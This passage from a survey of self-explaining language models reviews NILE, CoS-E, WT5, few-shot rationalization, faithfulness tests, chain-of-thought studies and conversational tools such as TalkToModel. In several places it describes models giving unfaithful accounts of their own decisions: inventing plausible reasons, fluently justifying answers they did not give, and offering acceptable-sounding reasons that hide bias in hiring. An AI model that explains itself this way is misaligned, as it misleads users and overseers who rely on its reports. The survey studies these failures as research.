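### Designs with a separate explainer

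Kumar and Talukdar tried to make the prediction depend on what the explanations say. Their system, NILE, has three explainers, each a GPT-2 language model trained on explanations for a single label (entailment, contradiction or neutral). For every pair of sentences, each explainer generates an explanation for its label, even when the case for that label is weak. Another network, the processor, reads the pair with each explanation and scores the corresponding label. NILE predicts the label with the highest score and shows the user the explanation for it.

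The processor could still choose the right label without using the content of the explanations. It might detect from the wording that an explanation supports entailment, then use only the two sentences to predict whether entailment is correct. Kumar and Talukdar therefore added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than explanations for the same label taken from other sentence pairs.

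To test whether the added examples made the processor use the content of the explanations, the researchers replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label. Without the added examples, accuracy on the validation pairs fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the processor had hardly used the content. With them, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, about the level of guessing. A more common test, which gives the processor the explanations without the sentence pair, would have favoured the wrong version. The processor that hardly used the content scored 69.4% on that test, and the one that used it scored 46.1%.

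NILE's predictions clearly depend on its explanations, but the test that showed this used explanations from other pairs, which NILE's processor had been trained to reject. An explanation about the right people that gives a wrong reason would be a harder test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases could remain after their fix. NILE also doesn't show why an explainer generated a particular sentence.

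A year earlier, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, had used a separate explainer mainly to improve answers. They collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, in a dataset called CoS-E. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

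The explainer, a GPT model, learned to write such explanations from the question and the answer choices. A BERT classifier then read the question, the generated explanation and each choice, so unlike the e-SNLI classifier, it did not have to rely on the explanation alone. The generated explanations raised its accuracy on validation questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. With human explanations at test time it reached 89.8%, but the people who wrote them already knew the correct answer.

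The classifier used the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 of them to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. People found the generated explanations less informative than human ones. Shown only an explanation, without the question, they picked the model's answer 42% of the time from generated explanations and the human's answer 52% of the time from human ones.

CoS-E also shows that explanations written in bulk by workers can be poor. Rajani and colleagues collected one per question, checked its length and its overlap with the question, and deleted obvious templates, but many nonsensical explanations remained. Narang and colleagues found "health complications" as the explanation for the answer "printer" to a question about what one fills with ink to print. When they asked workers to rate a sample of CoS-E's human explanations, only 16% passed.

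### WT5 and the effect on accuracy

WT5 writes the label and the explanation as one text. Its largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, where the previous best was 91.6%. Narang and colleagues showed workers 100 examples from each dataset with the predicted label, and passed an explanation if at least three of five workers said it supported the label. On e-SNLI, 90% of the model's explanations passed, compared with 78% of the human ones. On CoS-E, 30% of the model's explanations passed, compared with 16% of the human ones.

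These ratings measure plausibility, and some of the human-written explanations were careless. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

Several of these experiments compare accuracy with and without explanations, which is relevant to the proponents' belief that learning to explain doesn't make ordinary predictions worse.

| System and task | Without explanations | With explanations |
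|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, predict-then-explain, SNLI | 84.01% | 83.96% |
| Camburu and colleagues, explain-then-predict with attention, SNLI | 84.01% | 81.71% |
| NILE, SNLI | 91.49% | 90.73% |
| Rajani and colleagues, CommonsenseQA with 3 choices | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| Rajani and colleagues, CommonsenseQA with 5 choices | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| WT5, MultiRC (F1 score) | 87.6 | 86.6 |

MultiRC is a reading-comprehension task in which the explanations are passages copied from the text. Its F1 score combines the share of right answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Most of the losses are a point or less. The largest occurs where the classifier can't see the original sentences, a restriction that a single language model doesn't have. The only large gain is on the easier, three-choice version of CommonsenseQA, and it disappears on the five-choice version.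 In many of the new errors, the generated explanation contains the correct answer but the classifier chooses a different one.

Human explanations could also help as extra training material. On the five-choice version, Rajani and colleagues gave the classifier human explanations during training but none at test time, and it reached 58.2%, 1.5 points above the baseline. Camburu and colleagues reused the part of their network that turns sentences into numbers on ten other language tasks. Training with explanations made it significantly better on four tasks and worse on one.

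Overall, the belief holds up fairly well for accuracy. The evidence for a general improvement is weak.

### From half a million explanations to a few dozen

Few organisations would pay to collect a dataset like e-SNLI for every new task, so researchers looked for ways to use fewer explanations. Narang and colleagues trained a model on all the labels in e-SNLI but only 100 of the explanations. Label accuracy hardly changed, and the model's explanations still scored higher on BLEU than those of the previous best model.

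BLEU measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, and it is a poor guide to the quality of explanations. Camburu and colleagues found that a third human explanation scored 22.51 against the other two, while their predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 even though only about a third of its explanations were correct. On CoS-E, however, Narang and colleagues also read the outputs, and judged the explanations learned from 100 examples to be about as good as those learned from the full set. Learning to explain by copying passages took much more data, and on MultiRC the explanation score was zero with fewer than 10,000 annotated examples.

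The ability to explain answers could also transfer from one dataset to another. Narang and colleagues trained WT5 on e-SNLI together with MNLI, a dataset for the same task that covers many more kinds of text but has only labels. Raters accepted 82% of its explanations for MNLI. The predict-then-explain network of Camburu and colleagues scored 1.92% on MNLI, but it had not been trained on that dataset and the two groups graded explanations differently, so pre-training accounts for only part of the difference.

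Transfer to a different task was less reliable. A model that had seen explanations only in e-SNLI produced them for CommonsenseQA only after Narang and colleagues renamed parts of the input to make the questions look like inference problems. They published hand-picked successes but no ratings of the explanations. Even one of these successes was weak, since it justified buying a bass fiddle at a music store only by stating that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

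In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) also reduced the number of labelled examples. Their benchmark covers inference, commonsense questions, offensive posts and nonsensical sentences. For each task, a model trains on only 48 examples with explanations (16 per label for e-SNLI). The researchers repeated this with 60 random selections and tested on 350 examples each time. They left out the CoS-E dataset because it was too noisy.

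The models wrote their output in the form "[answer] because [explanation]". In one example from Marasović and colleagues, the model must choose the less sensible of two sentences, one about cleaning a stove with a cleaner and the other with a mop. The target output gives the mop sentence as the answer and explains that a mop is too large to clean a stove.

With so few examples, the input format strongly affected accuracy. For one question format, adding "premise:" and "hypothesis:" before the two sentences raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 40.7% to 75.0%. Without these labels, the model couldn't identify which sentence was meant to follow from the other.

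For the final models, three annotators judged whether each explanation justified the answer. They could answer "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", which counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Averaged over the four tasks and put on a scale of 100, the scores were:

| Source of explanations | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 50.6 |
| People | 76 |

Larger models did better. The version of UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters scored 14.8 points higher on average than the small one, but GPT-3 was still about 25 points below people. These scores cover only examples that the model had answered correctly. *ZARA* (2023), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, notes that this restriction may make the explanations look better than they are.

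Instead of training a model on 48 explanations for one task, developers now train an assistant to follow instructions in general, and a user can then ask it to explain an answer to almost any question. Nobody has to write explanations for each new task, but there is usually no set of human explanations to compare the model's with.

### Does joint training tie the explanation to the answer?

A model may write good labels and good explanations without using the same information for both. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith looked for a connection between the two inside T5 models with 220 million parameters, trained to write a label followed by an explanation (*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, 2020).

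They first compared these joint models with explainers that had not been trained on labels. A separate classifier predicted the answer from the explanation alone. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, its accuracy was 53.47% with the explainer's explanations, 62.00% with the joint model's and 84.84% with human-written ones. Training on labels as well therefore made explanations point more clearly to the correct answer. But the joint model could have generated an explanation to fit the label it had just produced.

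Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore ran two tests of association. Both need a score for the quality of an explanation, which they defined as

Q = accuracy(input and explanation) − accuracy(input alone).

Each accuracy figure is for a separate model that tries to find the correct answer. On three-choice CoS-E, human explanations raised accuracy by 21.26 points, while the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6.21 points. The joint model's explanations were therefore already poor before the tests began.

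In the noise test, the researchers added random numbers to the numerical representations of the input words. If the label and the explanation depend on shared computation, they should start to fail at about the same amount of noise. If one withstands much more noise than the other, the connection between them can't be strong.

Label accuracy and explanation quality broke down at similar noise levels. For the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it returned fragments of the question and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset, label accuracy dropped most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. The results for five-choice CoS-E and e-SNLI were similar.

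The attribution test measures whether the same input words influence both the label and the explanation. The researchers used gradients to rank the words by their influence on the label, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model on what remained. This lowered explanation quality more than hiding random words did. They then ranked the words by their influence on the explanation, and hiding the top-ranked words lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words did.

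Both results would be expected from a model whose explanations reflect its decisions, but other models could produce them too. Heavy noise garbles the whole input, so two unrelated networks of similar robustness might also fail at about the same noise level. Some words also matter to any competent reader. In the park example, hiding "nobody" would spoil both the label and any sensible explanation, even if separate parts of the network produced them. A useful control would take the label from one trained model and the explanation from another. If that pair passed the tests as easily, the results would depend more on the task than on the model.

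Wiegreffe and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness. If a model passes, its labels and explanations are associated, but the reason given in the explanation may not have caused the label.

Another way to look for a loose connection is to search for contradictions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) did this with the explain-then-predict model that used attention, in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. They trained a second network to take a premise and an explanation and generate a hypothesis that might have prompted the explanation. They then reversed the meaning of an explanation from the original model, for instance by deleting "not", and used the second network to generate a new hypothesis from it. Finally, they checked whether the original model responded to the new hypothesis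 with exactly the reversed explanation.

One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. Given the hypothesis that the guy is outside, it answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found that 82% used realistic hypotheses, which suggests about 443 realistic cases, or 4.51% of the test set. This is probably an undercount, because the search used only a few ways of reversing an explanation and accepted only exact matches. But three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so they may be rare in ordinary use.

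A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system that sees a dog in a picture when asked about animals but misses it when asked about huskies. It might then say in one explanation that there is a dog and in the other that there isn't. Both statements could accurately describe how it reached its answers, and the fault would lie in how it recognizes dogs.

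The snowboarding case is easier to interpret because the classifier in this model reads only the explanation, so the claim that snowboarding is not done outside did lead to the answer "contradiction". But the experiment can't show why the explainer wrote that claim just after writing the opposite about the same man.

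## Why the design suits large language models

A large language model becomes a self-explaining model when a user asks it for reasons. NILE needed three explainers and a processor, and the e-SNLI models needed half a million human explanations, but a current assistant needs only one more sentence in the prompt. Several features of large language models make this possible, though most of them make explanations easier to get, not more accurate.

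### The explanation is more text

An ordinary classifier needs an extra component to give reasons as well as labels, but a language model can explain its answer by continuing to write. Assistants often do so without being asked. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added "Provide a complete explanation." to half of the prompts. The models explained their answers in 92.8% of replies to those prompts and 58.3% of replies to the others.

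The drawback is that nothing distinguishes a report on the model's reasoning from any other plausible text. Later tokens can attend to earlier internal states, but nothing forces the network to use them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, and too far, when they argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without information about how that process went. An occlusion score, by contrast, has a defined relation to the model's output, even if it may be a poor explanation.

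### Prompts instead of training sets

Pretraining text is full of people giving reasons, for instance in textbooks, reviews and forum arguments. Instruction tuning adds examples of helpful replies, many of which include reasons.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested how far prompting could replace datasets of human-written explanations. They used the original GPT-3, which had about 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples, each with a question, its correct answer and an explanation. The prompt ended with a new question and its correct answer, and GPT-3 wrote the explanation.

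The researchers tested 250 questions from SNLI and 250 from CommonsenseQA. Three crowd workers compared each GPT-3 explanation with a human one from e-SNLI, CoS-E or ECQA. (ECQA is a later dataset for CommonsenseQA, and its writers also had to explain why the other choices were wrong.) In the first round, the examples in the prompts came from the same datasets. In the second, the researchers wrote their own explanations for the 115 example questions.

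| Human explanations | Examples in the prompt | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | from the dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | by the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | from the dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | by the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | from the dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | by the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

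Just 115 carefully written explanations were enough to match ECQA and come fairly close to e-SNLI. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. After seeing examples from CoS-E, GPT-3 even reproduced a misspelt phrase that recurs in that dataset, about rivers that flow "trough" valleys.

GPT-3 was still unreliable. All three workers accepted its explanation for only 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the inference questions. When it wrote five explanations per question, at least one was acceptable to all three workers for 79.5% and 51.2% of the questions, respectively. The researchers therefore trained a filter on the workers' judgments to pick out acceptable explanations. They proposed that people judge explanations instead of writing them, which is quicker and cheaper.

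However, GPT-3 was not explaining its own predictions in this experiment, because the prompt gave it the correct answer. The researchers chose this setup because pilot studies found that raters tend to mark down explanations of answers they disagree with. In a further test, GPT-3 wrote competitive explanations of correct answers to questions it had got wrong. It could therefore justify answers it would not have given, so skill at justification is no evidence of insight into how a prediction came about.

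### Working without the weights

Many people use language models through an interface that only accepts and returns text. Gradient methods need the model's weights, so these users can't apply them. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* lists this lack of access as one of the main obstacles to interpreting large models, along with their size. A self-explanation doesn't require access to the weights because the model returns it as part of the reply.

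Some attribution methods also avoid it. Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, only requires deleting words and querying the model again. But even this method can be hard to use through a text interface. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain how ChatGPT classified film reviews, but the interface gave them no token probabilities. They instead asked ChatGPT to state a number between 0 and 1 and used that as its output.

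ChatGPT tended to give round-number scores, which hardly changed when words were removed. It gave 0.9 to a review that read "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", and still gave 0.8 when only "One of the, movies" remained. When ChatGPT explained before it classified, 82.6% of words had an occlusion score of exactly zero.

Self-explanations are attractive to people who can't see inside a model, but those people also have fewer ways to check whether the explanations are accurate.

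### Answers without a fixed label

Attribution methods explain a number, such as the probability of "contradiction" for the park pair. But if a user describes two flats in 300 tokens and the model recommends the first in a 200-token reply, calculating how much each input token contributed to each output token would give 300 × 200 = 60,000 scores. Using the log-probability of the whole reply would reduce this to 300 scores, but those would mix the reasons for choosing the flat with the reasons for the wording.

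A self-explanation can address the choice the user cares about. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* gives the example of asking a model why it didn't choose option A, and notes that users can ask for a broad account or for the specific words that mattered. They can also ask follow-up questions.

The evidence for this advantage is thin because most experiments use tasks with fixed labels, partly because open-ended answers are harder to test. A researcher who changes a premise can count how often "contradiction" becomes "neutral", but has to judge whether two differently worded recommendations give the same advice. Comparing a model's explanations with human ones is also difficult. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people who check posts for hate speech may label the same post differently and give different but valid reasons. A model that is free to say anything can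 also make up evidence, which *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* treats as the foremost challenge for explanations in ordinary language.

### Cost

A self-explanation adds some tokens to a reply, whereas many attribution methods have to run the model many times. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews with ratings. They asked ChatGPT to classify each sentence as positive or negative and give every word an importance score from −1 to 1. In one version ChatGPT explained first, and in the other it answered first. These self-explanations were lists of scores, not reasons in sentences, so the researchers could compare them directly with attribution methods.

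Those two methods were occlusion and LIME. LIME deletes random sets of words, records the number ChatGPT states each time, and fits a linear regression to predict that number from the words that remain. Each word's coefficient is its score. The standard software makes 5,000 altered copies of each input. Huang and colleagues reduced this to an average of 183, but each explanation still took about 20 minutes.

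They used five measures of faithfulness, all based on how the output changes when words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the highest-scoring words are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, and should be small.

| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
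| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Explanation first | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Answer first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Answer first | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 |

No method was clearly best on all five measures, so Huang and colleagues suggest self-explanations as a substitute for LIME that takes less computation. But the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. If very different lists get similar scores, the measures may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues raise this possibility, because ChatGPT gives round numbers that often stay the same when words are removed. The result is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's lists are as good as LIME's, and it provides no evidence that the lists from either method are good.

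ChatGPT's scores also looked more like imitation than measurement. When the prompt included worked examples with precise scores, ChatGPT reused those scores. One example gave the word "great" a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a different review.

Suppose an explanation method runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of a 300-token input, for a total of 300,000 input tokens. A short self-explanation might take 80 extra output tokens. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time. If each costs as much as five input tokens, the self-explanation costs as much as 400 input tokens, and the other method costs 750 times as much.

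Other attribution methods take much less computation or much more. Deleting one token at a time takes only 300 copies, or about 90,000 tokens. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it may need about as much computation as a self-explanation. Integrated gradients repeats this at many points between a reference input and the real one. SHAP, which borrows from game theory, averages a word's effect over every possible subset of the other words. Zhao and colleagues note that the computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the number of words, so practitioners use approximations.

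Akimitsu measured how much it costs to ask for an explanation in words. The cost per correct answer rose from $0.028 to $0.031. Accuracy also rose, from 49% to 56%, so the cost per reply must have gone up by about a quarter. This increase understates the full cost of explaining, because most replies already included an explanation even when the prompt didn't ask for one.

### Reasoning first can improve the answer

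Text that a model generates before its answer can improve that answer by giving the model more than one step to work it out, whereas a post-hoc method can't improve an answer that already exists. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, substantially improved performance on complex reasoning tasks.

Many researchers came to expect the same benefit on almost any task that involves reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested this by collecting from 110 papers 1,218 comparisons between reasoning first and answering directly.

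| Type of task | Average gain from reasoning first |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| All others | 0.7 points |

Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed a similar pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but was small or absent on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

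Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from calculation. A model first wrote a plan, such as a short Python program for a mathematics problem. It then either answered at once or worked through the plan step by step, or the researchers ran the program on a computer. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a minor part of the gain. Most came from working through the steps, and running the program usually did better still. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by giving the model a place to calculate. The park pair needs no calculation, so a model would probably gain little from explaining that label first.

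That study tested prompts, whereas developers now train reasoning models to write long traces. Results for these models are also uneven. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), reasoning versions of models beat ordinary versions, often by large margins, on tasks that require recalling facts from a text or tracking changes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found reasoning models more accurate on four of six benchmarks. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, they reached the right answer after a detected mistake two to three times as often as ordinary models. The ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, which the study classes as a pattern-matching task.

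Reasoning can be useless or harmful on simpler tasks. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) switched reasoning on and off for sentiment analysis. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset of fine-grained emotions. On IMDB film reviews, reasoning models scored 4.8 points lower on average, although results varied widely. These reasoning models included some trained on other models' reasoning. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and barely affected Gemma4-31B. Both are far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

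The amount of reasoning matters too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) concluded that moderate reasoning works better than long reasoning or none on questions about what other people believe or intend. Some tasks gain very little from reasoning. When models predicted individual people's survey answers in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reasoning changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, while each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long.

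### Asking for an explanation can change the answer

Cai and colleagues showed that asking for an explanation can change a model's answers, but their opinion questions had no right answers. Huang and colleagues measured ChatGPT's accuracy on their film reviews under several prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 92% |
| Answer, then a score for every word | 88% |
| Score for every word, then answer | 85% |
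| Answer, then a few important words | 83% |
| A few important words, then answer | 80% |

With 100 sentences, chance could account for the smaller differences, but every request for an explanation came with lower accuracy. These explanations were word scores, an unusual form that may be a poor way to reason about a review. Akimitsu asked for explanations in ordinary language on multi-step problems, and accuracy rose by about six points. The models in that study could work through a problem before stating the final answer, so part of the gain may come from reasoning first.

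Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, ruled out that benefit by telling models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come from the instruction. Accuracy was higher than with a plain prompt in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 19.78% to 28.73% on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, but Gemma-3-27B fell from 36.18% to 34.16% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

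The average relative improvement of 15.57% makes the effect sound larger than it usually was. In one case, a rise from 1.44% to 2.88% counts as a 100% improvement. Many of the changes were under two percentage points, and some could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the same network with a different prompt is effectively a different model. This matters when an organisation asks for explanations only in some cases. Suppose an insurer prompts a model only to accept or reject claims. A customer complains, and the insurer runs the claim again, this time asking for reasons. The second run might reach a different decision. Even if the decision is the same, the explanation comes from the second run and may not fit the first.

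The insurer could avoid this by including the request for reasons in the prompt for every claim and treating the resulting answer as the official decision. It could also keep the original prompt and reply, and add the request for reasons after them. The decision would then stand, and the network could still attend to the text that led to it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation requires deciding and explaining to be separate. But if the insurer always asks for reasons, the effect of asking is part of how the model makes its decisions, and an explanation could still describe those decisions correctly.

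### What other methods offer

Attribution scores are calculated from the model's outputs or derivatives by a fixed rule, so unlike self-explanations, they can't be worded to make the model look better. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends job applicants. If "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" gets a high score, the employer has a reason to suspect bias, even without data on the applicants' gender. A self-explaining model that has learned to give acceptable reasons might mention only the applicant's experience.

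But a score doesn't show why a word mattered or how it combined with other words. Altering the input can also make a model behave strangely. In a case that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, cutting a question down until it was meaningless to people made the model more confident in its answer.

Mechanistic interpretability studies which parts of a network carry out which computations. For instance, researchers have identified neurons that copy earlier content. For the park pair, they might find a part of the network that detects "nobody" and raises the probability of "contradiction". This could expose a false self-explanation, because the evidence wouldn't depend on anything the model wrote. Such work requires the model's weights and a lot of expertise, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that it is too complex for most of the people who need explanations.

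Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Researchers have used probing to test whether a network's internal states contain information such as parts of speech. But Madsen and colleagues report that untrained networks can show correlations as strong as trained ones, which calls the whole method into question.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | What it produces | Expertise needed |
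|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Text only | Usually a short piece of text | Reasons in words | None to read it |
| Occlusion and LIME | Repeated queries, ideally with probabilities | From one run per word to thousands | A score per word | Some |
| Gradient methods | Weights | From one backward pass to many | A score per word | Some |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Weights and internal states | Often a research project | Parts of the network and their roles | A specialist's |

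Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could also put the results of other explanation methods into plain language for people without technical training. They warn that the model may leave out or invent causes, and recommend then verifying the text.

### Convenience and belief

These five advantages make the design convenient, but they give no reason to believe the explanations. A second model that saw only the question and the answer could also write explanations as text. It would need no training set or access to the weights, could cover open-ended answers and would cost little, even if it invented every explanation.

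The benefit of reasoning first is a partial exception. If a model solves far more mathematics problems when it writes out the steps, many of its answers must depend on having written them. Even then, some steps may have made no difference, and part of the gain could come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content. Where reasoning first brings no gain, we lack even this indirect evidence that the answers depend on the reasoning. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* found that explaining first did not make explanations more faithful, perhaps because the models could do those tasks without reasoning in advance.

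An answer that follows from its explanation can still be wrong. Akimitsu also added irrelevant passages to the microeconomics problems. When prompts asked for an explanation, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the share of replies in which the answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%.

We have reason to believe a model's explanation only if it is connected to what the model actually does. Such a connection is possible because the network can access its own earlier states, and a model may also have special knowledge of itself. There is also some behavioural evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models tried to predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question. Reading the original model's self-explanation made their predictions more accurate, by about 5 percentage points for the strongest predictors and 11 to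 12 for the weaker ones.

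## Explanations in conversation

A user who isn't satisfied with an assistant's explanation can ask why the model didn't give a different answer or what would have changed its answer, request simpler wording, or object. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and argued that AI systems should explain things in the same way.

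One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why P happened, they usually mean why P happened rather than some alternative Q, called the foil, which they often leave unspoken. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. In the program's table of features, a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. A beetle differs from a fly only in having two eyes, and a bee differs only in having four wings and a stinger. "It has five eyes" therefore explains why the program answered "fly" rather than "beetle", but is useless to someone who expected "bee".

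People also give only one or two causes out of many, and they choose them with the listener in mind. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a person who already knew about George's character, the circumstances, or neither, and they tended to pick a cause that this person didn't know. Giving more information can do harm. In another experiment, people who predicted a student's grades from his weekly study hours made less extreme predictions when they were also given irrelevant details about him.

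Explanation is social and follows the rules of cooperative conversation: it should be true, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs. A model's reply can be relevant and clear without being faithful.

People who work with explanations say they want dialogue. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. All but two asked for some form of dialogue before the interviewer raised it, and one more agreed when asked. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague about a diagnosis. But 24 participants also wanted the system to state how accurate its explanations were, and one complained of having no idea whether an explanation was correct. A chatbot already offers dialogue, but it can't provide a dependable measure of its explanations'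 accuracy. The participants were also describing a system they had not yet used, and all of them knew explanation tools better than an ordinary chatbot user does.

### What a follow-up reply depends on

Each reply in a chat is a new piece of generated text, and the earlier exchange is part of its prompt. If the model has given an answer y and an explanation e to the input x, and the user asks q_1 and later q_2, the two replies r_1 and r_2 follow

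p(r_1 | x, y, e, q_1) and p(r_2 | x, y, e, q_1, r_1, q_2).

When writing a follow-up reply, as with a first explanation, the model can attend to the internal states behind its original answer. It loses this access if the software drops the early part of a long chat. If the software deletes the reasoning trace after each reply, the model also loses the states for that trace.

The reply can also attend to everything written since the decision. For example, a model might explain "contradiction" for the park pair by saying that a woman is a person. One user then asks, "So the word 'nobody' had nothing to do with it?" and another asks, "Did the word 'nobody' give it away?" The most natural reply to the first user is that the model compared the meanings, and to the second that "nobody" was a strong clue. The decision was the same in both chats, so if the replies differ in this way, at least one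 of them was shaped more by the question than by the decision.

To test for this, a researcher could edit the transcript, changing the model's answer from "contradiction" to "neutral", and then ask the model why it gave that answer. A faithful reply would express some surprise. A fluent defence of "neutral" would suggest that the model justifies whatever answer is in the text, and we should then trust its defence of "contradiction" less.

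### Calling a tool or answering directly

Some dialogue systems avoid this problem by using a language model only to interpret the question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built one for classifiers that use tabular data, such as patient records. A user might ask what the classifier predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. A T5 model translates this into commands that filter the records, change the BMI values and run the classifier. As T5 generates the commands, the software assigns zero probability to any token that would break the command language's grammar. It then runs the commands and puts the results in a prewritten template. In the published example, the classifier predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these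 patients, and for 69.9% after the change. If the user then asks about "them", a command retrieves the earlier filter.

For questions about which features mattered, TalkToModel runs LIME with four settings and a version of SHAP, and scores each result by

Σ_{k=1}^{K} (1/N) Σ_{n=1}^{N} |f(x) − f(x + ε_n ⊙ m_k)|,

where f(x) is the predicted probability, ε_n is random noise and m_k is a mask that confines the noise to the k features ranked highest. K is half the number of features. Disturbing the features that really matter should move the prediction most, so the system shows the ranking with the highest score.

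The weak point is translating the user's question into a command. The best parser produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of test questions, depending on the dataset. A wrong command can yield a true answer to a question the user didn't ask. The templates give some protection because they restate the conditions, as in "On data with age greater than 30.0".

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offers similar analyses. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. Each person used one system to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier and the other system to answer five more.

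| Group | System | Questions completed | Completed answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning group | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

Health workers got about 49% of all questions right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, figures obtained by multiplying the last two columns. They were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel. Of the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One person in the machine-learning group preferred to look at the data.

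These effects are large, but the questions tested whether people could find information, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The health workers made nearly half of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features, because answering them took several steps through the menus. The study therefore shows that conversation makes analyses easier to get, but it didn't test whether people could tell when the classifier was wrong.

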